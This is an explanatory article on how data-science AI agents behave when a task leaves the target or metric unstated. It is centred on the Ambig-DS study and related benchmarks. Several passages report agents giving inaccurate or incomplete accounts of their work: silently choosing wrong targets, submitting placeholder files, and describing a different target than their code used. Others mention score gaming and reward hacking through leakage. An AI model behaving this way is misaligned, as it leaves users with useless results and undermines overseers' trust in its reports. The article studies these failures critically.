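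The range of target tasks is narrow as well. *DSBench* kept only contests with a training file, a test file and a sample submission, so that a program could split the data. Of the 51 that became target tasks, 38 come from Kaggle's "playground" series of practice contests. In all 51, the target is a ready-made column, so the agent never has to construct it from other records, as it does for the request about lost customers.

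Researchers could separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of the benchmark by removing the metric from the DSBench tasks too. The most common metrics in DSBench are ROC-AUC and two measures of numerical error, so many of the tasks should be suitable. The same edit would work on other collections, such as DSGym, a framework from Together AI that includes MLE-bench and 92 other Kaggle contests. DSGym stores each task as data files, a prompt, an evaluation metric and background details, so a researcher could delete the metric from the prompt and leave the scoring unchanged.

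## What agents do when the target or metric is left open

Stoisser and colleagues ran five data-science agents on both versions of every Ambig-DS task. The agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All five models were available by May 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was released in October 2025.

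The agents in this comparison could not ask questions. The prompt for a target task contained the contest description, the location of the files, and an instruction to run the code itself and produce the submission file. An agent could still mention an assumption in its final answer, which is a short summary for the user.

### Scores and choices without a stated target

Every agent did worse on the tasks with an ambiguous target. In the table, a score of 1 matches the best known result and a score of 0 is no better than the baseline.

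| Agent | Clear version | Ambiguous version | Drop (95% interval) | Right target | Wrong target | Invalid or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.32) | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.35) | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.23) | 55% | 39% | 6% |
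| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) | 27% | 63% | 10% |

The last three columns classify the runs on the ambiguous version. The percentages are consistent with one run per task. To calculate the intervals, Stoisser and colleagues resampled the 51 tasks 10,000 times and recomputed the average drop each time. None of the intervals includes zero.

More capable models were not reliably safer. When the target was not stated, GPT-5.4 lost almost half its score and chose a wrong target most often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a wrong target least often. GPT-5.4 Nano's score dropped the least, partly because it was only 0.49 even with the target stated.

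Stoisser and colleagues call the wrong-target runs unflagged misframings. An unflagged misframing is a valid result for a task the user did not intend, delivered without notice that the agent made a choice. Such runs account for most of the lost points. When Gemini 3 Flash trained on the real target, it averaged 0.85, and when it trained on anything else, it averaged 0.17. Runs without a valid submission score zero, so these figures reproduce its overall result:

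0.43 × 0.85 + 0.43 × 0.17 + 0.14 × 0 ≈ 0.44

In one of these runs, on the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash added the columns for casual and registered rentals, named the sum "count", and trained a random forest to predict it. The code ran and the file was valid, but the score fell to 0.692, from 0.937 on the clear version of the task. In a separate run, the agent could ask a question and learned the real target, and the score returned to 0.937.

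The agent's column was badly wrong as a measure of demand. It is the sum of two columns with the same average, so it averages twice the real number of rentals. Yet 0.692 is far above the 0.17 that Gemini 3 Flash averaged on its wrong-target runs, probably because the real rentals make up half of the sum. The case is a good example of how an agent invents a target, but the loss is usually larger.

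### How often a guess would be wrong

The wrong-target rates of 39% to 63% are similar to those of an agent that chose between the two columns at random or always chose the same one. Random choice would be wrong 50% of the time on average. Always choosing val_1 would be wrong on 20 of the 51 tasks (39%), and always choosing val_2 would be wrong on 31 (61%). These comparisons are calculated from the released task list and do not appear in the *Ambig-DS* paper.

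Excluding failed runs makes the comparison fairer. Among valid submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a wrong target 42% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano exactly half the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 70% of the time. If either of the last two had chosen by coin toss, a rate that high would occur less than one time in 100.

A tendency to choose val_2 could explain much of the excess, since many machine-learning datasets put the target in the last column. But it can't fully explain GPT-5.4's errors, because always choosing val_2 would have been wrong on at most 31 tasks and GPT-5.4 was wrong on 32. On at least one task, it must have wrongly used val_1 or built another target, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bicycles. The published results do not break the wrong targets down by column.

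An agent that always interprets an ambiguous task the same way would also repeat its mistake. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a study of coding models, compared up to 25 answers to the same programming task. When the description left out details, the answers became 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, the models used the same interpretation in every answer, and it was often not the intended one. If data-science agents behave similarly, a user could not rely on rerunning the agent to reveal an ambiguous target.

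The wrong-target rate therefore measures how often a user will get a useless result, but it is weak evidence that the agent was careless. Even an agent that noticed the ambiguity and considered it sensibly would choose the wrong column about half the time, because the researchers made the columns hard to tell apart and gave the agent nobody to ask.

### Why right-target runs scored so well

When the target was hidden and they happened to choose the right column, all five agents scored much higher than they averaged on the clear version, even though hiding the target should not make an agent better at prediction.

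| Agent | Clear version, all runs | Ambiguous version, right target | Ambiguous version, wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Stoisser and colleagues attribute this to selection. They think the runs with the right target come disproportionately from tasks in which the real column was easier to identify.

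Part of the gap arises because the average for the clear version counts any failed runs as zero, while the average for right-target runs excludes failures. If Gemini 3 Flash failed on 14% of the clear tasks, as it did on the ambiguous ones, its valid runs on the clear tasks would have averaged about 0.73. That still leaves a gap of 0.12, and the same adjustment leaves gaps of 0.12 to 0.18 for the other agents.

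Selection is a good explanation for the rest. When Gemini 3 Flash could ask about the target, it trained on the real column in 96% of runs, but those runs averaged only 0.63, so the anonymous files were no easier to work with. The tasks where it chose the right column without asking must therefore have been ones on which it tends to score well.

This explanation raises a problem for the benchmark, though. If the agents had no way to identify the real column, the tasks they got right would be close to a random sample of the suite, and their scores would not be consistently high. The pattern suggests that some tasks contained a usable clue and also tended to produce high scores. In those tasks, the real target might be more closely related to the features than the decoy is. A few such tasks would be compatible with the earlier checks, in which six methods picked the right column 49% to 63%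 of the time. Researchers could test this by comparing each agent's scores on its right-target runs with its scores on the clear versions of the same tasks.

Selection also affects the estimate of how much a wrong choice lowers the score, because the averages of 0.85 and 0.17, which differ by 0.68, come from different tasks. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash would also have averaged 0.85 on the clear versions of the 22 tasks it got right. It must then have averaged about 0.46 on the clear versions of the other 29 to reach its overall average of 0.63. Choosing the wrong target would therefore have lowered its score by roughly 0.29 per task, less than half of the 0.68 difference.

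### When the prompt omits the metric

Performance on the metric tasks also fell for every agent. These scores are on a different scale from those for the target tasks.

| Agent | Clear version | Ambiguous version | Drop (95% interval) | Intended objective | Other objective | Abdicated | Invalid or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 75% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
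| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 38% | 13% | 49% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 54% | 18% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 51% | 13% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 72% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

Stoisser and colleagues report that agents lost 15% to 35% of the score they got on clear tasks. That range fits four of the agents, but by the paper's own figures GPT-5.4 Nano lost about half.

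The failures took two main forms. In a misframing, the agent built a real model but optimized it for an objective the contest did not use. In an abdication, it submitted something that required no real modelling, such as a copy of the sample submission file or the same prediction in every row. Together these account for 16% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, 62% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 19% to 46% of the other three models' runs. Stoisser and colleagues call both forms silent failures because the scoring program accepts the submitted file.

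One example of misframing comes from Random Acts of Pizza, a contest to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed. The original prompt specifies ROC-AUC as the metric and the probability of success as the output, while the ambiguous version mentions only scoring against held-out outcomes. Both versions specify the column to predict, "requester_received_pizza". Claude Haiku 4.5 trained suitable classifiers for that column but submitted a 0 or a 1 for each request instead of a probability.

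As with the subscription company's customers, hard labels discard most of the ranking that ROC-AUC measures, and Haiku's score fell from 0.589 on the clear version to 0.340. These scores are presumably normalised, since a raw ROC-AUC of 0.340 would be worse than random guessing. When Haiku could ask and learned that the metric was ROC-AUC, it scored 0.609, slightly higher than on the clear version. This suggests that differences of a few hundredths in a single run mean little.

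Haiku's labels would have been the right output for a contest scored by accuracy. Its mistake was to provide only labels without a reason, when it had already calculated probabilities or could easily have done so. If it had provided a column for each, the user could have used either.

Abdication is harder to interpret. An agent might give up because the metric is missing, but also because the dataset is large, the task is difficult or the budget is limited. When agents could ask a question, Haiku's abdication rate fell from 21% to 5%, but the other four agents' rates hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 Nano still abdicated in 46% of its runs. Most of the abdications would therefore probably have happened even with the metric stated. The combined range of 16% to 62% overstates the harm from ambiguity, and the misframing rate of 5% to 18% is a better guide to it.

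Some abdications may not have been silent either. The language model that sorted the runs was instructed to count a run as an abdication even if the agent said it had copied a baseline file, so the count could include agents that did poor work but told the user "this is only a placeholder".

The sorting appears fairly reliable. Stoisser and colleagues had Claude Haiku judge each run five times and took the majority verdict. The five judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.78, and a human reviewer changed 5.9% of the verdicts. When GPT-5.4 repeated the exercise, no figure changed by more than four percentage points.

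### Noticing a gap and telling the user

The scores don't show whether an agent that made a wrong submission never noticed the missing information or noticed it and went ahead anyway. Stoisser and colleagues therefore had a language model examine every substantive run on the ambiguous versions, looking separately at the trace, which contains the agent's written reasoning and code, and at the final answer.

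The table covers the tasks that leave the target unspecified. An agent names the gap when it writes something like "no target column is specified" in its trace, and hints at it when it makes only a vague remark. The best outcome in the final answer is an overridable assumption, where the agent states its choice and invites the user to change it.

| Agent | Trace names the gap | Trace hints at it | Trace shows no sign | Answer gives an overridable assumption | Answer only names the choice | Answer mentions no assumption |
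|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% | 4% | 65% | 30% |

Gemini 3 Flash noted in 64% of its traces that the target or metric was left open, but it never invited the user to correct its choice in its answers. Only GPT-5.4 did, in about two runs.

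This is stronger evidence of a problem than the wrong-target rate. An agent can't avoid wrong guesses when two columns are equally plausible, but it can always add a sentence such as "I predicted val_1; tell me if you meant val_2". A careful agent would therefore have a wrong-target rate near 50% and a rate of overridable assumptions near 100%. The rate of overridable assumptions is also meaningful whether or not the user wanted the column that the original contest used.

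"Silent" is too strong a word for some agents' failures, however. Gemini 3 Flash named its choice in three-quarters of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so in more than half of theirs. A user who knows the file might catch the error on reading "I trained the model to predict val_2", but one who doesn't would probably take the sentence as a routine description of the work. Stoisser and colleagues count both situations as unflagged. They also do not report how often answers named the choice in wrong-target runs, so the share of those runs that gave the user no hint is unknown.

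The results were much clearer on the metric tasks, where no agent said in any trace that the metric was missing. Only Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it, in 9% of its runs. GPT-5.4 stated its choice of objective in 18% of its answers, and the other agents never did.

One reason for the difference may be that an agent has to name a target column in its code to train a model, so it must choose visibly between two unexplained candidates. It can proceed without a stated metric because modelling software comes with default metrics and the sample file shows which columns to fill in. The cause could also be agents' memory of the public contests or another difference between the two suites.

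Gemini 3 Flash pursued the intended objective in 75% of its metric runs even though 91% of its traces showed no awareness that anything was missing. Its usual approach suited most of the contests. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, calls a similar pattern "safety-by-luck". In five of its cases, the instructions used a verb, such as "finalize", that could mean more than one action. No model pointed out the ambiguity, though some happened to choose the less risky reading.

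Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the drop on the metric tasks occurred because agents didn't notice the ambiguity, while the drop on the target tasks occurred because agents sometimes didn't notice it and sometimes noticed without saying so. The first conclusion assumes that the trace fairly records what the agent considered. A data scientist who always submits probabilities might not write down that choice, and an agent might not either. The audit also depends on a language model's judgement, and the published agreement figures cover the sorting of metric runs, not this audit.

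Work on question answering supports the distinction between noticing an ambiguity and telling the user about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, with no film specified. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, the models almost always answered directly, and even the Claude models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

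The recognition rates overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, because many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would score 100%. The models are also old by current standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Su and Cardie suggest that training models to give answers people find useful also trains them not to express uncertainty, but they did not test this explanation.

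The agents in *Ambig-DS* had another reason to continue without asking. Their instructions required a submission file and offered no way to get a reply, so stopping to ask would have left the user with nothing. Making a choice was sensible, but the agents reported it poorly. The setting may have contributed to the poor reporting. The tasks look like data-science contests, in which only the file counts, and an agent trained on many such tasks may have learned that the closing summary doesn't affect its score. The rate of overridable assumptions could be higher when the request reads like a message from a colleague.

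Other agents sometimes disclose their assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined 1,922 responses to requests with missing details. The responses came from deep research agents, which search for sources and write reports. A manual check of about a tenth of the responses found that some agents acknowledged the ambiguity and then continued under explicit assumptions. The paper therefore sorts the responses into three groups, "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware". Gemini 3 Flash would fall between "Assume" and "Unaware", since it often recognised the gap in its working notes but never told the user that its choice was an assumption they could correct.

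### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since May 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Stoisser and colleagues made their tasks and scoring programs public so others could repeat the experiment, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on these models yet.

The closest evidence comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which tested 11 models from the two companies on a different kind of gap. In one of its three settings, a child-welfare agency receives calls about children who may be at risk and decides which cases to investigate. The request is for a model that predicts "re_referred", whether someone reports the child again within six months, to inform future decisions about which cases to open.

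The task makes clear which column to predict, but not which quantity the agency needs. Families in the cases it opened also received services such as counselling, which may have prevented another report. A model trained on all the records predicts what happens under the agency's past decisions, which Zhang and Coston write as E[Y | X]. To decide whether to open a case, staff need the risk if they do nothing, written as E[Y(0) | X]. Here X stands for the facts about the child, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome without an investigation.

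One way to estimate the second quantity is to train only on cases the agency did not open. This works if, among children with the same recorded facts, those whose cases were not opened had the same underlying risk as those whose cases were, and if the agency left some cases unopened for every combination of facts. The healthcare and employment settings have the same structure, with enrolment in a care programme or job training in place of the investigation.

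Zhang and Coston tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. The table shows the results when the prompt contained no advice about the problem.

| Setting | August models: suitable code | September models: suitable code | September models: problem acknowledged, code not suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 (23%) | 86 of 150 (57%) |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 (2%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
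| Employment | 36 of 180 (20%) | 117 of 150 (78%) | 21 of 150 (14%) |

The newer models often told the user about the problem without solving it. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged it in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and produced suitable code in none. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in all 30 and produced suitable code in 24. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that acknowledged the problem but left it in the code, 63 explicitly warned that the predictions did not represent what the risk would be without an investigation. This comes close to stating an assumption the user can override, because the user learns which quantity the predictions represent and which they don't.

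The newer models had the skill to write suitable code, and did so in 1,345 of 1,350 responses across the three settings when the prompt explained in ordinary language how the decision could affect later outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions. The August models wrote suitable code in only 51% to 57% of responses to the least detailed of these explanations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, with similar results. In Zhang and Coston's test, it neither acknowledged nor solved the problem in any of its 90 responses to the unaided prompts. On Ambig-DS's target tasks, it named the gap in 2% of traces and never stated an assumption that the user could override. This similarity is some reason to expect that the newer models, which were more open in Zhang and Coston's test, would also disclose more on Ambig-DS.

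It is not a strong reason, because the newer test, by Zhang and Coston, was more favourable to disclosure. They asked for code in a single reply and never ran it, so the explanation was a large part of what the user would read. Their prompts also gave every column a meaningful name and stated that families in opened cases received services. An agent that opens a file and finds only columns named val_1 and val_2 has much less to reason from, and it may have spent an hour training models before it writes its final answer.

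## Why ordinary checks miss a wrong framing

A user will usually check an agent's work before acting on it. Suppose the manager of the subscription company is forecasting revenue and needs to know which customers will cancel within 30 days, but the agent has trained a model to predict which customers will be inactive for 60 days. This model could pass most of the usual checks, because they test how well the agent did the task it chose, not whether the manager wanted that task.

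### Running the code, opening the file and reading the score

Code can run without errors whether it labels customers by inactivity or by cancellation, so a successful run doesn't show that the framing is right. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data and found that failures were "rarely simple execution errors"; some came from mistaken beliefs about what the data meant. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined 790 wrong values from data agents and traced most of them to the wrong slice of data or a wrong conclusion from outside evidence, not to arithmetic.

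Running the code can expose a wrong target only if the code checks the target against a fact from outside the agent's analysis. For example, if the billing department recorded 160 cancellations in the 30 days, one extra line could stop the program if the target column does not show 160 lost customers.

Predictions of inactivity also pass the file check, which requires only one row per customer and a number in each row. A sample file with the heading "cancelled_within_30_days" instead of "lost" would help, because the agent or a reviewer could compare that heading with the training data.

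A good validation score is more persuasive, but the agent calculates it from the target column it chose. For the six customers in the earlier example, a perfect model of inactivity would have an ROC-AUC of 1 when validated against inactivity. Against cancellations, the same predictions would get 0.5, no better than guessing, because they rank B and E, who are still paying, above A, who cancelled. A wrong target can even produce a higher validation score than the right one, as the decoy in the bicycle task would. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) recorded what it calls circular validation in 69% of 800 agent runs. Those runs covered research tasks in general, and the figure doesn't show how often the target was at fault.

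Zhang and Coston cite an algorithm widely used in American healthcare that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions appeared accurate for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Exposing the problem required a separate measure of health, because more data on costs would not have revealed it.

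The manager could do something similar by labelling a few past customers by hand, but only customers on whom the definitions disagree would help. C is lost under both definitions, and D and F under neither, so labels for any number of customers like them would fit either target. Labelling a customer like A, who used the service until the day before cancelling, would reveal the mistake.

### Asking a second model to review the work

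A second model given the same request and files has no more information about the manager's purpose than the first. It may detect that the request allows another definition of "lost", but it can't determine which one the manager meant.

Models have become fairly good at recognising flawed methods under favourable conditions. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested them on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each containing a design from a published paper and a version of it with a planted flaw. Models got full credit only if they identified the original in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about 78% to 79% of pairs, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 managed 43%. The models had the research context and a sound design for comparison, whereas the manager's reviewer would see only the agent's version.

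Repeated reviews have a similar limit. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), two AI models each read solutions to scientific coding problems eight times. Of 81 defective solutions, the models missed 7 in all sixteen readings in one arm of the study and 19 in the other. Both raters judged that the written task did not determine the right answer for 4 of the 7 and 13 of the 19. The numbers are small, and some of the "defects" may be correct code, because an independent audit found errors in the benchmark's reference answers. But the results suggest that more reading can't make up for a detail missing from the task.

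The manager can make the review more useful by telling the second model what the list is for. If that isn't possible, the second model can list the other definitions the request allows and report which customers each would add or remove. The manager could then choose a definition, which the second model still couldn't do.

### Reading the report

The manager knows the purpose, so having the manager read the report should be the best of these checks. But it works only if the report defines the target precisely. "The model identifies customers at risk of being lost" fits both definitions. "The model identifies customers who will not use the service for 60 days, including those who keep paying" would probably alert someone forecasting revenue to the problem.

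An agent can also predict the wrong target and describe it as the right one. In one response in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare setting, the agent said it ranked cases by the risk of another report if the agency did not investigate, but its code trained a model on all past cases, including those the agency had investigated. When the prompt explained the setting in ordinary language, Zhang and Coston classified 131 of 1,619 responses from the August models (8.1%) as misleading about the intended target, but only 2 of 1,350 from the September models. With the newer models, vague descriptions are therefore a greater concern than false ones.

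A reader may also adopt the agent's choice. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned each AI agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agents selected the one their agent favoured. Some would have chosen it anyway, but because the assignment was random, the agents' preferences did not reflect a better understanding of the problem. The manager could guard against this by writing down a definition of a lost customer before opening the report.

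### Leakage, invented results and score gaming

A misleadingly good result can have other causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Problem | Test question | Example at the subscription company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong framing | Would the user accept the target and metric after hearing exactly what they are? | The agent predicts inactivity for a manager who needs cancellations |
| Data leakage | Will all the information the model uses be available when it has to make a prediction? | A list for 1 March relies on log-ins from later in March |
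| Invented result | Can someone trace the reported figure to code that ran on the data? | The report gives an accuracy that the agent never calculated |
| Score gaming | Did the agent raise the score by a route that bypasses the task? | The agent finds the file of hidden outcomes and copies it |

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular customer churn dataset, defines leakage as accidentally training a model on information that would not be available at deployment. It cites a catalogue of 294 papers across 17 fields with documented leakage. In one common form, an analyst processes all the data together before splitting off the test set, so information about the test cases influences the model.

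Leakage inflates the score for the chosen target. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measures this by running each analysis with and without the leak:

inflation = held-out ROC-AUC with leakage − held-out ROC-AUC without it

This test can't detect a wrong target. If the agent predicts inactivity without leakage, the score accurately measures how well it predicts inactivity.

When an agent invents a result, its report does not match its work. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, found that the code agents ran did not always support their final reports. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an automated judge compared research papers written by AI agents with the underlying work. The papers failed 38% of the checks on whether their numbers were traceable, but only 1% of the checks for values typed directly into the code. Invented numbers may therefore be much rarer than numbers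 attached to the wrong piece of work. A misframed result can pass both checks, because every number may come from code that ran as described.

Score gaming also tends to leave evidence in the logs. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditing models from three companies used explicit criteria for misconduct to review the logs of runs known to contain gaming, and they flagged it every time. The log of a misframed run may contain nothing those criteria forbid, so the same auditors could correctly call it clean.

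### A case that depends on the prediction date

Suppose the agent does predict cancellations within 30 days of 1 March, and one of its features is the number of days each customer used the service in March. A customer who cancelled on 12 March couldn't use the service afterwards, so the feature partly records the outcome. The model scores very well, and the report describes the model accurately.

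The figures come from code that ran, so they are not invented. Whether there is leakage depends on when the manager needs the list. On 1 March nobody has usage data for March, so a model that relies on it is useless for a forecast made that day. But if some cancellation records are missing and the manager wants to reconstruct, at the end of April, which accounts closed in March, the March usage data is available and legitimate to use.

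The agent therefore can't answer the leakage question until someone settles the forecast date. If the manager asked for a forecast on 1 March, the agent made a leakage error. If the request left the date open and the agent chose the end of April without saying so, the leakage results from the wrong framing.

Using a feature that leaks the answer may or may not be gaming, depending on whether the agent recognised the leak. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical models, treats leakage at prediction time as a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended work. That is reasonable if an agent recognises that a feature gives away the answer and keeps it anyway. An agent that used the same feature because it misunderstood the date made an honest mistake. The code and score would be identical in both cases, though the trace might show the difference.

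### Hidden problems in data preparation

An agent can also misunderstand the files before it builds a model. Chen and Arifuzzaman give an example in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* of a file that lists all the members of the S&P 500 in one cell for each date. An agent that read only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns for one share instead of the whole index.

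The benchmark DiscRun-Bench contains 33 task variants built on ten datasets with known hazards. Some prompts name a hazard, while others leave the agent to discover it. A program gives separate scores for whether the prepared data are correct and whether the agent warned the user about the hazards. The second score relies on keywords in the agent's answers, so it could miss an unusually worded warning.

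An agent's record on one kind of hazard is a poor guide to its record on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to mention the need to convert units in 0 of 19 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 19. But when a file's format did not match its documentation, Sonnet failed to mention the mismatch in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in 18 of 18.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then had Haiku write a short plan before starting, listing the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. Afterward, a model and an automatic format check reviewed the answer, and Haiku could try again. With this procedure, the share of hazards Haiku mentioned rose from 74% to 90%. For hazards the prompt had not named, it rose from 57% to 74%.

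The mean task score rose by 0.18. The plan contributed about 0.10 and more tolerant handling of the answer's format about 0.09. The review and retry added only 0.01, and a few tasks got worse. The reviewing model saw the answer but did not test it against the data, so a more thorough reviewer might add more. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not improve with the procedure.

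Few of the hazards in DiscRun-Bench concern framing. Using future information is leakage, making up rows is fabrication, and leaving a unit unconverted is a mistake whatever the user's goal. The closest to a framing error is undeclared partial coverage, where the agent analyzes only part of the population the user asked about. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that asking about hazards in advance makes a capable agent more open about them, but it doesn't test whether asking would also lead an agent to question its target.

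### When a column changes its meaning

Sometimes the meaning of a column changes partway through the data. The subscription company might have counted paused accounts as cancelled until 2024 and then stopped. Cancellations would appear to fall that year even if customers behaved as before.

*Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes how Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, tested for this problem by turning its own past analyses into tasks for Anthropic's coding agent. Every run succeeded when the task was to combine untidy administrative spreadsheets. Nesta then used data with a major change in reporting and methodology in the middle of the series.

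| What the prompt said about the change | Runs that produced a comparable series |
|---|---|
| Deal with any changes in reporting and methodology as appropriate | none |
| A change took place in a specified year | about 20% |
| The exact change in definition | all |

The runs with the general instruction all returned what Nesta calls "a clean, confident, wrong dataset". Giving the agents the year was not enough in most runs either. They could make the adjustment, but they needed to know what the numbers had measured before and after. Nesta first ran its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change with Claude Fable 5. It doesn't give the number of runs, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

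Another of Nesta's tasks is closer to a case where the agent chooses an estimand without flagging it. The agent was asked to estimate average effects from a survey. It reported effects for individuals on every run in R, but effects for the population when it used Python. Nesta considers both defensible and attributes the difference to the most popular software in each language. A user who specified Python for convenience would have changed which question the agent answered, and neither a code check nor a format check would have revealed the change.

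### An illustration of what happens to the wrong list

The following example and its figures are invented. Each of the six customers pays €20 a month. The manager needs a list of cancellations (A and C) but receives an accurate list of inactive customers (B, C and E).

The finance team removes three customers from its forecast and expects €60 a month instead of €120. Only two cancel in March, which leaves the company with €80 a month. The list was wrong about three of the six customers, but the forecast was off by only one customer, because missing A partly offset the false alarms for B and E. The team could easily mistake that for ordinary forecasting error. It would find the real cause only by comparing the names on the list with the customers who cancelled.

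The marketing team offers the customers on the same list a discount of €5 a month. C cancels anyway, B and E stay, and A, who wasn't on the list, also leaves. The team reports that the discount kept two of the three customers on the list, so the campaign looks like a success. But neither of the two had been about to cancel, and the company now earns €10 a month less from them. If the team withheld the discount from some listed customers, it would see that they stay without it, but it might conclude that the discount was too small rather than that the list was wrong.

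The agent's target column remains in the company's database under the heading "lost". When the next analyst, human or AI, is asked to predict lost customers, they will find a column that seems to match the request exactly. The original request was ambiguous because the records had no such column. Now the task looks clear, and the new model will use the agent's definition unless someone checks how the agent created the column.

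## When an agent should ask, and whether agents can tell

The manager would have avoided these losses if the agent had asked, before any modelling, whether "lost" meant cancelled or inactive. But people use agents to save time, and an agent that checked every open detail would save very little, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### Asking whenever there is a choice

Stoisser and colleagues propose that an agent should ask exactly when more than one framing is admissible. With C(o) as the set of admissible framings, their rule is:

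ask if and only if |C(o)| > 1

If C(o) has only one member, the agent should adopt that framing and start work.

This is good advice for the ambiguous bicycle task, where the two columns look about equally plausible and using the wrong one badly damages the predictions. It is less convincing for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen. The mean and the median are both reasonable and need different code, so under the rule the agent would have to ask, even though the two figures are nearly the same. The rule still works if we count them as one framing because such a small difference isn't relevant to any decision, but that requires a judgement about how much the difference matters, which the formula leaves out.

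The rule also ignores how likely each framing is. Suppose the manager has asked for lost customers five times and meant cancellations every time. Inactivity is still a reasonable reading of the sixth request, but the manager would probably find it tiresome to be asked which one they meant. Gomm and colleagues call balancing choosing for users against consulting them a key challenge, and leave it open.

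### Weighing the question against the mistake

An agent can use decision theory to strike that balance. Let w be the chance that the most likely framing is wrong, L the loss from working under a wrong framing, and c the loss from asking a question, including the user's time and any delay.

1. If the agent doesn't ask, it adopts the likeliest framing. This is wrong with probability w, so the expected loss is w × L.
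2. If the agent asks and gets a correct answer, it avoids that loss but pays c.
3. Asking is therefore worthwhile when w × L > c.

The table applies this to two requests from the manager, with invented figures.

| | Chart for the manager's own use | List for a discount campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the likeliest definition is wrong (w) | 50% | 5% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | €10 | €4,000 |
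| Expected loss without asking (w × L) | €5 | €200 |
| Cost of a question (c) | €15 | €15 |
| Advice | don't ask | ask |

The agent is much less certain about the chart than about the campaign list, but it should draw the chart without asking. If the definition is wrong, the manager will see that from the title, and the agent can redraw the chart in minutes. The campaign list is probably right, but a mistake would send discounts to thousands of customers who shouldn't get them, so the agent should ask about the list. Under the Ambig-DS rule, the agent would ask both times, since both requests have two reasonable readings.

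The two rules agree when asking has no downside, so that c is zero. The agent should then ask whenever w × L is above zero, meaning that another framing might be the intended one and choosing wrongly would do some harm. These are roughly the conditions for an ambiguous task in Ambig-DS, which must have at least two reasonable framings that lead to different work. Stoisser and colleagues also did not count the wait for a reply towards the agents' time limit, so their rule suits their experiment. But a user whose time is valuable needs the rule that includes c.

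The cost rule is also a simplification, because it treats all wrong framings as equally harmful and assumes that an answer always resolves the ambiguity. If some wrong framings are more harmful than others, the agent should start from the framing with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely one. If only four answers in five resolve the ambiguity, the value of asking the campaign question falls from €200 to €160.

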